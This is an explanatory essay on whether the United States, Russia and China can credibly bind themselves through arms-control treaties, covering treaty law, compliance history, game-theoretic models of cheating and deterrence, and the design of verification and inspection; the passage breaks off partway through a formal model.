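# Can the United States, China and Russia bind themselves? Great-power compliance with arms-control treaties

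## What does it mean for a state to be bound by an arms-control agreement?

Arms control is cooperation between rival states to limit their weapons or the ways they use them. The standard definition, from the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin in 1961, covers all military cooperation between "potential enemies" that aims to make war less likely, less violent if it comes, or less costly to prepare for. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue of treaties for the US Congress, still uses that definition. Because the definition is based on an agreement's purpose, an agreement can qualify without reducing any weapons. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 counts as arms control, and so does a treaty that allows both sides more missiles than they have.

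Arms-control agreements are uncommon even under this broad definition. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) counted about 225 since the earliest identifiable one in 1713. That is fewer than one a year worldwide, and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The count includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles, as well as demilitarised zones and written agreements that fall short of treaties. Only some of the 225 are agreements that great powers made freely with their equals.

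Arms-control agreements are scarce partly because no outside authority enforces them. If a builder takes a deposit and disappears, the customer can sue and the state will help collect the money, but a government that catches another hiding missiles has no such recourse. Under international law, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. But the legal procedure for disputes over ending a treaty usually leads to a conciliation commission whose report is not binding. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto them.

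Misplaced trust also carries large risks. States can often develop new weapons in secret, and Vaynman points out that a state that wrongly counts on mutual restraint may end up worse off than if it had paid for the weapons. Arms control therefore depends on *credible commitments*, promises that others can believe because keeping them will still be in the promiser's interest when the time comes.

### Obligation, compliance, durability, effect

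People who argue over whether a treaty "worked" are often arguing about different things. *Legal obligation* is what the law requires of a state. *Compliance* is behaviour that matches what an agreement requires, whatever the reason. *Durability* is how long the agreement lasts. *Effect* is the difference between what the state does and what it would have done without an agreement.

States sometimes comply with an agreement that does not legally bind them, and compliance does not always require them to change what they do. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty that would have capped each side at 2,250 long-range missile launchers and bombers. It never entered into force, so neither side had a legal duty to carry it out. Both pledged to follow its terms anyway, until President Ronald Reagan announced in 1986 that it would no longer guide American decisions.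 The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for such agreements, notes that the Soviet Union would have had to give up roughly 270 launchers and bombers, while American forces were already below the cap and could have complied without any cuts, or even grown.

The Congressional Research Service judges that the nuclear agreements of the Cold War rarely forced either side to significantly change the forces it had planned. If that is right, a good record of compliance with those agreements is only weak evidence that either side would have kept an agreement that did require such changes.

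A treaty can end without anyone having broken it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against long-range missiles, lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Whether or not that decision was wise, it was not a violation, because the treaty gave each side a right to withdraw.

A state can also comply with some parts of a treaty and not others, so compliance has to be judged for each obligation. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, capped warheads and required each side to admit inspectors. In January 2023 the US State Department reported that it could not certify Russian compliance because Russia was refusing inspections. In the same report, the department judged that Russia had probably stayed under the warhead cap.

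### How a treaty begins and ends

A treaty passes through several stages before it binds anyone, and there are several ways out of it.

*Signature* usually comes first. If a treaty calls for ratification, signing it does not yet commit the state to its terms. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, however, the state must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The United States has been in this position since 1996, when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which would ban all nuclear explosions. The Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, and no president since has asked it to vote again.

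*Ratification* is the formal act by which a state accepts a treaty as binding after completing its domestic approval procedure. In the United States, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote of the Senate, though presidents can also make binding executive agreements without one. A state can sometimes reverse its ratification, as Russia did in November 2023 when it withdrew its 2000 ratification of the CTBT. The formal notice of the withdrawal, the United Nations' *Russian Federation* (2023), includes Russia's assurance that it remains a signatory.

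A treaty's duties begin at its *entry into force*, and each treaty sets its own conditions for this. The CTBT cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and 35 have done so. A treaty with only two parties can also stall. The Senate and the Russian parliament both approved START II, a 1993 agreement on deep cuts in deployed warheads, but the Russian side attached conditions that the Senate never met, and the treaty never took effect.

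*Expiry*, the simplest ending, happens when a treaty's term runs out, as New START's did on 5 February 2026. A fixed term is not necessarily a weaker commitment than an unlimited one. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, had unlimited duration but lasted 31 years. New START ran for its full ten-year term and the five-year extension it allowed.

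*Withdrawal* means leaving a treaty by the procedure it provides. Arms-control treaties commonly include a "supreme interests" clause that allows this. New START's version, set out in the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026), allowed a party to leave if it decided for itself that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject had put its supreme interests in jeopardy. The treaty would then end three months after notice. No outside body reviews the decision, so strictly speaking, such a treaty obliges a state either to keep the limits or to give three months' warning that it will stop. The American departure from the ABM Treaty in 2002 is the standard example of withdrawal.

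*Suspension* means no longer carrying out some or all treaty duties while remaining a party. The general law of treaties permits it if the treaty provides for it, if the parties consent, or if the other side has seriously violated the treaty. In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending New START. It said it would keep to the numerical limits but no longer take part in inspections, data exchanges or consultative meetings. The State Department called the move "legally invalid", because New START had no provision for suspension, and then stopped sending Russia the twice-yearly US data.

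In treaty law, a *material breach* is a serious violation, either repudiating a treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its purpose. When one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach of the INF Treaty over a new cruise missile. In February 2019 it suspended its own obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and it left the treaty that August. Russia denied the breach and made accusations of its own. No court ruled on either side's charges. Because the system has no judge, each government usually decides for itself whether the other has broken the treaty.

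### What the limits count

Nuclear treaties use a few technical terms. A *warhead* is the part of the weapon that explodes. A *delivery vehicle* is a missile or bomber that carries nuclear warheads, and a *launcher* is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle from which a missile is fired. *Strategic* weapons are, roughly, those that can strike the other side's homeland from long range. They are intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. New START did not cover shorter-range, or *non-strategic*, nuclear weapons.

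The distinction between deployed and stored weapons causes the most confusion. A deployed warhead generally sits on a missile in an operational launcher, while a stored warhead sits in a depot. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and limited launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not, to 800. It did not limit warheads in storage. For missiles, the parties counted the warheads actually on board. Bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons in peacetime, so negotiators agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20. A fleet of 50 bombers thus added 50 to the official total but could have carried at least 800 warheads.

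Stored warheads matter because a state can *upload* them, which means putting them onto missiles or bombers already in service. A state with 400 missiles, each built to carry three warheads but loaded with one, could deploy 800 more warheads without building a new missile. Both the United States and Russia hold reserve warheads that they could upload, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Upload is one route to *breakout*, a rapid build-up beyond agreed limits before the other side can respond.

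Definitions like these can affect how much a treaty constrains a state. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia agreed to cut their "strategic nuclear warheads" to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 31 December 2012. The text did not define the phrase, so each side could use its own method of counting, and it had no provisions for checking the result. The treaty was also due to expire on the day of the deadline, so neither side could have violated the limit before then. New START replaced it nearly two years early. The Moscow Treaty was nonetheless fully ratified, and the US Senate approved it by 95 votes to none.

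### The main agreements

In the table, "Russia" includes the Soviet Union, whose treaty obligations passed to Russia after 1991. The "Joined by" column covers only the United States, Russia and China, though many of the agreements had other parties.

| Agreement | Subject | Signed / in force | Joined by | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | 1963 / 1963 | US, Russia | In force |
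| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Spread of nuclear weapons | 1968 / 1970 | US, Russia, China | In force |
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | Ban on biological weapons | 1972 / 1975 | US, Russia, China | In force |
| ABM Treaty | Missile defences | 1972 / 1972 | US, Russia | Ended 2002 (US withdrew) |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Launchers for long-range missiles | 1972 / 1972 | US, Russia | Expired 1977 |
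| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | 1974 / 1990 | US, Russia | In force |
| SALT II | Long-range missile launchers and bombers | 1979 / never | US, Russia (signed only) | Never in force |
| INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | 1987 / 1988 | US, Russia | Ended 2019 (US withdrew) |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty | Tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy arms | 1990 / 1992 | US, Russia | Russia left in 2023; US suspended it that year |
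| START I | Strategic warheads and delivery vehicles | 1991 / 1994 | US, Russia | Expired 2009 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Unarmed observation flights | 1992 / 2002 | US, Russia | US left in 2020, Russia in 2021; in force for others |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | Ban on chemical weapons | 1993 / 1997 | US, Russia, China | In force |
| CTBT | All nuclear explosions | 1996 / not yet | US, Russia, China (signed; none now a ratifier) | Not in force |
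| New START | Strategic warheads and delivery vehicles | 2010 / 2011 | US, Russia | Expired February 2026 |

China joined none of the agreements covered here that set numerical limits on strategic nuclear forces, and none of those agreements is in force. It is a full party to the NPT, the BWC and the CWC, but none of these caps the size of its nuclear arsenal. The American broadcaster PBS notes in a list of nuclear agreements that China never signed the 1963 test ban.

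On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and announced a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Their joint statement is the newest document to carry the names of all three powers. It is a *political commitment*, a pledge between governments that, unlike a treaty, is not legally binding. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the statement laid out no steps towards limits on arsenals. The presidents also reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", words that Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. The association's December editorial, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), says that the United States is still not negotiating arms control with either Russia or China.

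## Why would a state keep an agreement that no one can enforce?

The usual explanation is that rivals expect to keep dealing with each other. A state that cheats on an arms limit may gain from it this year, but the other side can retaliate in later years. If the state would lose more from retaliation than it would gain by cheating, even a purely selfish government has reason to comply. Analysts can work out when this is true using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

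### The arms race as a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two rival states must each decide, once, whether to build a weapon or hold back. The best outcome for each state, worth T, is to arm while the other holds back. The second best, worth R, is for both to hold back. The third, worth P, is for both to arm, since both spend money and neither gains an edge. The worst, worth S, is to hold back while the other arms. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make this a *prisoner's dilemma*. As an illustration, let T be 5, R be 3, P be 1 and S be 0, though nobody has measured the real values.

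By arming, a state gets 5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival arms. Arming is better either way, so both states arm and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Promising beforehand does not help, because each would still do better by breaking the promise.

The outcome can change if the states face the same choice every year and neither knows which year will be the last, because each can then make its own restraint depend on the other's. In the harshest version, which game theorists call a *grim trigger*, both hold back until one catches the other cheating, and then both arm for good. No outside power has to carry out this threat, because a state that expects its rival to arm does best by arming too. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) gives the example of spy satellites,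 where each superpower could protect its own by threatening to shoot down the other's.

Whether the threat works depends partly on how much a state cares about later years. The *discount factor*, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a state puts on the next period relative to this one. It reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship will not last. A benefit ten years away counts for about 35 per cent of the same benefit today if δ is 0.9, but less than 1 per cent if δ is 0.6.

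### How good does detection have to be?

Let p be the probability that the other side detects cheating in any one year. A state that cheats gains T − R that year. If the other side catches it, it loses R − P in every year that follows. Today that stream of losses is worth (R − P) × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which equals (R − P)δ / (1 − δ). Cheating does not pay if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

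T − R ≤ p(R − P)δ / (1 − δ)

Rearranging gives the detection rate needed to keep a selfish state honest:

p ≥ (T − R)(1 − δ) / [(R − P)δ]

The threshold is the same for a state that plans to cheat every year until someone notices. R is 3 and P is 1 throughout the table.

| Case | T | δ | Detection needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain from cheating, patient states | 5 | 0.9 | about 11% |
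| Small gain from cheating, impatient states | 5 | 0.6 | about 67% |
| Decisive gain from cheating, patient states | 20 | 0.9 | about 94% |

With an 11 per cent chance of detection each year, cheating would not be worthwhile, even though a persistent cheater would have a better than even chance of going five years without discovery. A detection rate this low is plausibly enough to discourage cheating on limits for large arsenals, because twenty hidden warheads would add little to the 1,550 that New START allowed each side to deploy.

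The weapons could be exactly the same in the 67 per cent case, but the leaders expect war, or the collapse of the agreement, fairly soon, and so have less to lose from retaliation. Below δ = 0.5 even certain detection would not deter them. In the model, a fixed expiry date could also undermine the agreement, because nobody can punish cheating in the final year, which should tempt both sides to cheat the year before, and so on back to the start. Fearon attaches little importance to this unravelling because small changes to the model remove it, such as letting the players be unsure when the last period comes.

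At 94 per cent, inspectors would have to catch almost every violation within a year. This applies to a weapon that could decide a war before the other side caught up. Deep disarmament could make ordinary warheads this decisive, because twenty hidden ones matter much more if the other side has none. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models two evenly matched states that may build up arms until a one-period breakout no longer gives either enough of an advantage. Very low limits may therefore need better monitoring than high ones. If T rises above 21, with the other numbers unchanged, no inspection system is good enough.

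Even the 94 per cent figure is probably too low, because the formula assumes that the victim survives to retaliate. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) compares states facing large first-strike advantages to two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings does not restrain them, however long they expect to live, because whoever is shot first cannot retaliate.

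A state is also harder to hold to a deal when it gains less from it. If its payoff from mutual restraint is 2 instead of 3, the detection rate needed to deter it from cheating triples, from 11 to 33 per cent. In Fearon's 1998 model, too, lopsided agreements between equally powerful states are harder to enforce, because the side with the worse deal is more tempted to renege. That model measures monitoring by the delay before a state can detect and answer a violation. The delay was short under the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the air, since each side could easily tell if the other had resumed testing and could then do the same.

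### When one side expects to grow stronger

So far the payoffs have stayed the same every year, but in reality, power shifts. A state that is weak now but expects to be strong later has trouble making a credible commitment, because its rival can foresee that it will be able to demand better terms. This problem can arise even if neither state is mistaken or unusually greedy. In Fearon's 1995 account, both sides understand each other's motives perfectly and still cannot strike a bargain that would leave both better off than war.

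Before the First World War, German and Austrian leaders feared Russia's growing army even if Russia never used it against them, because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and unsettle Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid an attack, but Fearon writes that such a deal would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing".

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) calculated how large a shift in power must be to lead to war. Two states divide a territory, and fighting destroys a share d of its value. One state's chance of winning is about to rise by D. If both states care enough about the future, the other state prefers to fight now whenever D(1 − d) is greater than d. If war destroys a fifth of the value, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If war destroys half, D would have to exceed 100 percentage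 points, which is impossible.

A war between nuclear powers could destroy far more than half of what they were fighting over, so by Powell's numbers no shift in power would make preventive war between them worthwhile. The commitment problem would more likely appear in negotiations, where the declining side would want a permanent cap and the rising side would want no cap or one it could reopen. Arms-control treaties usually allow withdrawal at a few months' notice, which further weakens the rising side's promise.

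An arms limit can also be part of the solution, since it restricts the military strength that is shifting. Fearon points out that a rising state may have reason to limit its own new strength if doing so removes its rival's motive to attack. In Powell's model, when states bargain over sources of power, such as high ground, small concessions that shift power gradually need not lead to war, but a large shift can. By the same logic, two rivals should find it easier to cut their forces in small matching steps than all at once.

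Weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first create a similar problem within a single crisis. A state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to attack first, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. Fearon doubts that this often causes war by itself. Even in 1914, he argues, leaders did not think that one side would attack no matter how they settled their disputes. In a later model, from *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), Fearon shows that two states can limit their arms only so far before one of them would rather attack. Robert Trager extends that model in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) and finds conditions under which a greater offensive advantage leads to better outcomes.

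Shifting power also weakens the case for making states care more about the future. Dustin Tingley finds that when one side expects to lose bargaining strength, a greater chance of continued dealings makes war more likely. A declining state that cares more about the future has more to lose by waiting while its position weakens.

### A long future makes terms harder to settle

Two states must choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and there are always many ways to write an arms treaty. Fearon's 1998 article combines the problems of choosing and enforcing an agreement. Two states must first choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite and can hold out in the hope that the other gives in. Once one concedes, they play the repeated prisoner's dilemma under the terms of that deal.

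In this model, a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach. If a treaty will govern relations for decades, a state gains a lot by getting the version it prefers and loses relatively little by waiting another year. Fearon gives an example in which getting the preferred version is worth 20 per cent more than accepting the other side's, and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the slowest outcome the model allows, the chance of agreement within a year is about 63 per cent. With a discount rate of 2 per cent, the same formula gives only 18 per cent.

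The arms race of the 1950s may have been a contest of this kind. In June 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output", and that America should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon reads the memo as an argument for holding out. The talks that led to SALT I in 1972 also fit the model. By then satellites could do much of the monitoring, and the main obstacles were disagreements over which missiles to count, what relative levels to set, and how many missile defences each side could have.

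The result depends on there being only two possible deals. Fearon acknowledges that when negotiators can compromise between the two, bargaining theory gives no clear answer about whether a longer future causes delay. He also identifies a selection effect: states that expect an agreement to be unenforceable have little reason to negotiate seriously, so the negotiations historians can study are mostly those in which enforcement already looked manageable. If negotiators in those cases worried little about cheating, that does not show that cheating is rarely an obstacle.

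### Trust as a belief about motives

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, trust does no work. Each state knows that the other would like to cheat, and relies on its fear of the consequences. The political scientist Andrew Kydd starts from a different uncertainty. Some states really do prefer mutual restraint to taking advantage of a rival, and others do not, but from outside it is hard to tell which is which. Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation", in a passage quoted in E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*

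How much trust a state needs depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose a state gets 3 from mutual restraint, 2 from arming alone, 1 if both sides arm, and 0 if it holds back while its rival arms. Let t be the probability it assigns to the rival having the same preferences and also holding back. Restraint is then worth 3t on average, and arming is worth 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t, so the state should hold back if t is at least 0.5. If being cheated would be a disaster, worth −8 instead of 0, t has to be at least 0.9. Two peaceful states can therefore end up in an arms race because neither is sure enough that the other will hold back.

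Words alone do little to raise t. Fearon's 1995 article shows why in the related case of a state trying to prove its willingness to fight. If a state loses nothing by making an announcement, it will make whichever one serves it best, and a rival learns nothing from it. The three presidents' reaffirmation in Shenzhen that a nuclear war must never be fought has this weakness, because a government planning a build-up could have signed it just as easily.

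Gestures can do more if they are risky. In Kydd's theory, a state can show that it is trustworthy by making a gesture that is too risky for an aggressive state but not for a peaceful one. That is possible when trustworthy states are willing to run greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones are. Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who pulled Soviet forces out of Afghanistan and eastern Europe in the late 1980s. A leader bent on expansion would hardly have given up those positions, and the withdrawals eventually convinced even very suspicious Americans.

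The example fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because models of this type are compatible with many patterns of behaviour. The theory also does not explain why Soviet aims changed. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, noted that there was little empirical work on when such reassurance succeeds.

### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray, one of the best-known critics of arms control, argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that agreements to limit arms must be "either impossible or unimportant". The more motivated states are to fight each other, he reasoned, the less interested they will be in limits that matter, while states with no such motive do not need the limits. Gray called this the Arms Control Paradox, and supported it with the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the US-Soviet talks from 1969 onwards. In his view, the fate of the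 agreements in each case reflected relations between the powers and did not change them.

*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge 2026), a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, sharpens the argument by claiming that hostile states use treaties to hold back American programmes and ignore terms that become inconvenient. Dodge notes that Moscow greatly increased its number of strategic warheads after the 1972 agreements. Trachtenberg (2025), writing for the same institute, applies the argument to the present, claiming that Russia and China will not accept meaningful limits because their build-ups serve their aim of displacing the United States as the leading power.

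Gray is right about both ends of the range, as the payoffs above help to show. Between friends, T is no higher than R, so nobody is tempted to cheat and a treaty adds little. Between the bitterest enemies, at least one side prefers an open arms race to any limits on offer, so P is higher than R for that side. Political scientists call this *deadlock*. Inspection cannot fix it, because the punishment for cheating is an arms race, which that side already prefers. Rivals between these extremes are tempted to cheat but still better off if both hold back, and for them a monitored agreement can prevent an arms race. The paradox holds in general only if great powers are never in that middle position.

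The political scientist Matthew Evangelista's reading of the 1950s supports Gray. He concluded that most American officials preferred the risk of an arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with Moscow. But Fearon's reading of Dulles suggests that at least some of them were waiting for better terms. A refusal to sign doesn't show whether a state wants no deal or is holding out for a better one. The same doubt applies to Trachtenberg's claim about Russia and China, since neither hostility nor a build-up shows by itself that no acceptable limit exists.

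The treaties of the Cold War make it hard to argue that arms control between rivals is impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the partial test ban less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Rivals do not have to share a purpose to sign a treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* shows how the ABM Treaty could appeal to Americans who wanted disarmament, to those who wanted a stable balance, and to those who wanted an advantage over Moscow.

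The charge that arms-control agreements are unimportant is harder to dismiss. SALT I capped launchers but not warheads, so the Soviet build-up that Dodge describes did not in itself violate the treaty. The build-up does suggest, though, that the treaty missed much of what mattered. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom have argued more generally that states make agreements only as deep as they expect to be able to enforce. The Arms Control Association's *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, a review of Michael Krepon's history of arms control, credits the administration of George H. W. Bush with agreements that came "when they were most needed". This common rejoinder does not help much, because the Cold War was then ending and Gray would have expected agreements to come easily.

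Sibylle Bauer makes a more modest case for arms control in *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms*, arguing that it now includes exchanges of information and other confidence-building measures. Even when these measures do not limit weapons, they can raise the chance of detecting a build-up, and so might help two rivals move from an arms race towards a limit they could keep.

### What the models leave out

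The models mostly represent a state as a single actor with one set of aims. In practice, the officials who negotiate a limit may not control the armed forces or weapons laboratories that must comply with it. Powell shows that rival domestic factions can cause a war that a unified state would have avoided, because neither faction can commit to how they will share power later. Domestic opponents of an agreement can also disguise their motives. According to Fearon, American officers who said that SALT I would be hard to monitor often simply disliked its terms.

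The simple game also starts afresh each year, but a missile hidden this year is still there next year, so the advantage from cheating grows for as long as it goes undetected. Fearon's 2011 paper notes that prisoner's dilemma models also leave out the option of using the weapons. Once attack is possible, better monitoring may not always help. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme and waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. In this model, improving the state's monitoring can encourage the rival to seek the bomb. Inspections that help verify compliance may also expose a state's military weaknesses, a trade-off that Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have modelled.

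Perhaps the models' largest omission is uncertainty about what counts as cheating. Kenneth Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) emphasised that retaliation can support cooperation only if states can tell cooperation from defection. The Moscow Treaty did not define the warheads it limited, so the two sides had no agreed standard for judging each other's counts. Even when the rules are clear, a government that expects its rival to cheat may mistake an innocent repair or a late report for a violation.

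Such errors do serious damage under a grim trigger. In the first case in the table, a detection rate of 11 per cent is enough to deter cheating. If there is also a 5 per cent chance each year that a false alarm sets off a permanent arms race, two honest states would keep their agreement for only 20 years on average. Because the agreement is then worth less to both, the detection rate needed to deter cheating rises to about 21 per cent. Governments can reduce the damage by punishing for a limited time, and in practice they have often retaliated less than they could. But lighter punishment deters less, so if a cheater faces five years of renewed competition instead of a permanent race, the original threshold rises from 11 to 27 per cent, even with no false alarms.

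## Can verification take the place of trust?

Those calculations took detection rates as given. In practice, governments need satellites and inspectors to detect violations, and they have to open their own bases to the other side. *Verification*, the work of collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is complying, can replace much of the trust an agreement would otherwise need. A state that can count its rival's missiles does not have to assume anything about its rival's intentions. But inspectors may see more than the weapons they came to count, so a state also has to consider what it risks by letting them in.

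### How states check

*National technical means* are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which it uses to monitor others without their help. They work best on large objects that take a long time to build. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a study of satellite monitoring, notes that digging one American Minuteman silo left about 1,100 cubic metres of earth beside the hole. In 2021 private analysts using satellite images found hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months. Under the SALT agreements of the 1970s, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what the other needed to see to check compliance.

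Satellites can count silos but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the SALT agreements limited launchers because counting warheads would have required on-site inspections that Moscow refused.

In a *data exchange*, each side tells the other what weapons it has and where they are. New START required one every six months, and every missile and bomber carried its own identification number. Between exchanges, *notifications* kept the inventory up to date. Russia, for example, had to report when a new mobile launcher left its factory. The State Department had counted more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. Declarations like these help even if neither side trusts them, because each side can check specific claims using satellites and inspectors.

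The last tool is *on-site inspection*. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. The State Department counts 328 inspections by both sides, all before the pandemic halted them in March 2020. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile. Their hosts either opened it in its launcher or removed the front section and drove that to another building, with the inspectors watching all the way. A cover hid the design of the warheads, so the inspectors counted the bumps in the cover and compared them with the number of warheads declared for that missile. If the hosts said an object under the cover was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

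The inspection procedure had gaps. After inspectors named a base, the hosts had an hour to lock it down, and Morić and Korda report that Russia could often move mobile launchers out in that time. Russian inspectors complained that the rigid covers on American Trident missiles might conceal more than the eight warheads allowed. Neither side could enter the other's warhead depots.

Inspectors could also check only a small sample of missiles. Suppose a state has put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and its rival uses all ten of the year's inspections of deployed weapons on missiles picked at random. The chance of finding at least one overloaded missile is about 65 per cent. If the state has overloaded only one missile in a hundred, the chance is about 10 per cent. Such a system is likely to catch large-scale cheating within a year or two. It could easily miss a small violation, but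 a small violation would matter little under limits as high as New START's.

The INF Treaty was harder to verify because it banned a whole class of missiles, many of them on vehicles that could move at night. Inspectors checked the declared stocks, watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles and confirmed that bases had closed. Each side could also make 185 short-notice visits over 13 years: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five.

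Each side could also keep inspectors at the gate of one missile factory on the other's territory. The Soviet factory still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile that looked much like the banned SS-20. The Americans developed a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted ones (Coe and Vaynman 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*). It measured the second stage, where the two types differed, through the closed canister. Moscow still complained later that the images were several centimetres larger than the agreed size, according to the article's appendix.

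The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the two sides had planned from the start. The Russian cruise missile that Washington later called a violation appeared after that.

### How often should inspectors go?

Each inspection takes money and effort, and most find nothing. A simple game shows how often an inspector should still inspect. A state chooses whether to comply or violate, and an inspector chooses whether to inspect. The state gains b from a violation that the inspector misses and loses d if caught. The inspector loses c by inspecting and L by missing a violation.

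| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | inspector −c, state 0 | inspector −c, state −d |
| Inspector stays home | both 0 | inspector −L, state +b |

Let b be 2, d be 8, c be 1 and L be 20. No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspector always comes, the state complies, but then the inspector is wasting money and has reason to stop. Once the inspections stop, the state has reason to violate, which gives the inspector reason to return. In the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, both players choose at random, so neither can predict what the other will do.

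The inspector has to inspect with probability b/(b + d), or 20 per cent, which is just often enough that the state gains nothing by violating. The state has to violate with probability c/L, or 5 per cent, which is just often enough that an inspection is barely worth its cost.

In this game, punishing violations more severely does not reduce them. If the penalty d rises from 8 to 18, the inspector needs to come only 10 per cent of the time, and the state still violates 5 per cent of the time. Each player's behaviour depends on the other's payoffs, so the inspector responds to a heavier penalty by inspecting less, until cheating is as tempting as before. With fewer inspections, the chance of an undetected violation rises slightly, from 4 to 4.5 per cent. Cheaper inspections would do more good, since halving c halves the rate of violations.

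The result changes if the inspector can commit to a plan first. Rudolf Avenhaus, Morton Canty and Bernhard von Stengel, who have applied such games to arms control, call this *inspector leadership*. Suppose the inspector announces that it will inspect 21 per cent of the time and cannot go back on the plan. The state now expects to lose slightly by violating, so it complies. The inspector's expected loss falls from 1 to 0.21. Heavier penalties also become useful. With d at 18, the inspector can promise about half as many inspections and still deter every violation.

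This promise is itself hard to believe, because once the state complies, every further inspection looks like a waste of money. A standing inspection agency with its own staff and budget makes the promise more believable. Morić and Korda observe that on-site inspections rarely uncover direct violations. In the game, inspectors should find nothing if the commitment works, because nobody is cheating, so critics could easily misuse this fact as evidence against inspections. But inspectors may also find nothing because they are looking in the wrong places, and their record alone cannot show which explanation is right.

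Two assumptions make inspection look more effective than it is. One is that an inspection always finds the violation. If inspections find only half of violations, they must take place 40 per cent of the time instead of 20 to deter cheating, and if they find fewer than one in five, even constant inspection will not deter it. The other assumption is that punishment follows automatically. In practice, governments first have to agree on what the evidence means. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that satellite photographs and seismic traces can at best identify suspicious activity, and that judging this activity is far more subjective and political than detecting it.

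### The price of being open

The inspection game also treats an inspection as harmless to a state that complies. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman drop that assumption, and their model gives a different explanation for why arms control is rare. States can usually make cheating visible by granting enough access, but they often refuse because the same access would expose their military weaknesses.

In the model, two states divide something worth 1 in each period. One, the builder, can arm. The other, the monitor, can make an offer or take a costly step such as attacking or building up its own forces. The builder decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it may then secretly invest in weapons. Under a deal, the monitor offers the builder a larger share in return for not arming.

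The first possibility is a *closed deal*, in which the monitor relies only on its own intelligence. Coe and Vaynman show that one is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

where

- δ is the discount factor;
- λ is the chance that one period's investment produces the new weapons;
- τ is the chance that the monitor detects an investment that has not yet succeeded;
- k is what the investment costs the builder;
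- W is the total payoff the builder can expect once it has the new weapons;
- V is the total payoff it can expect if the deal collapses before it has them;
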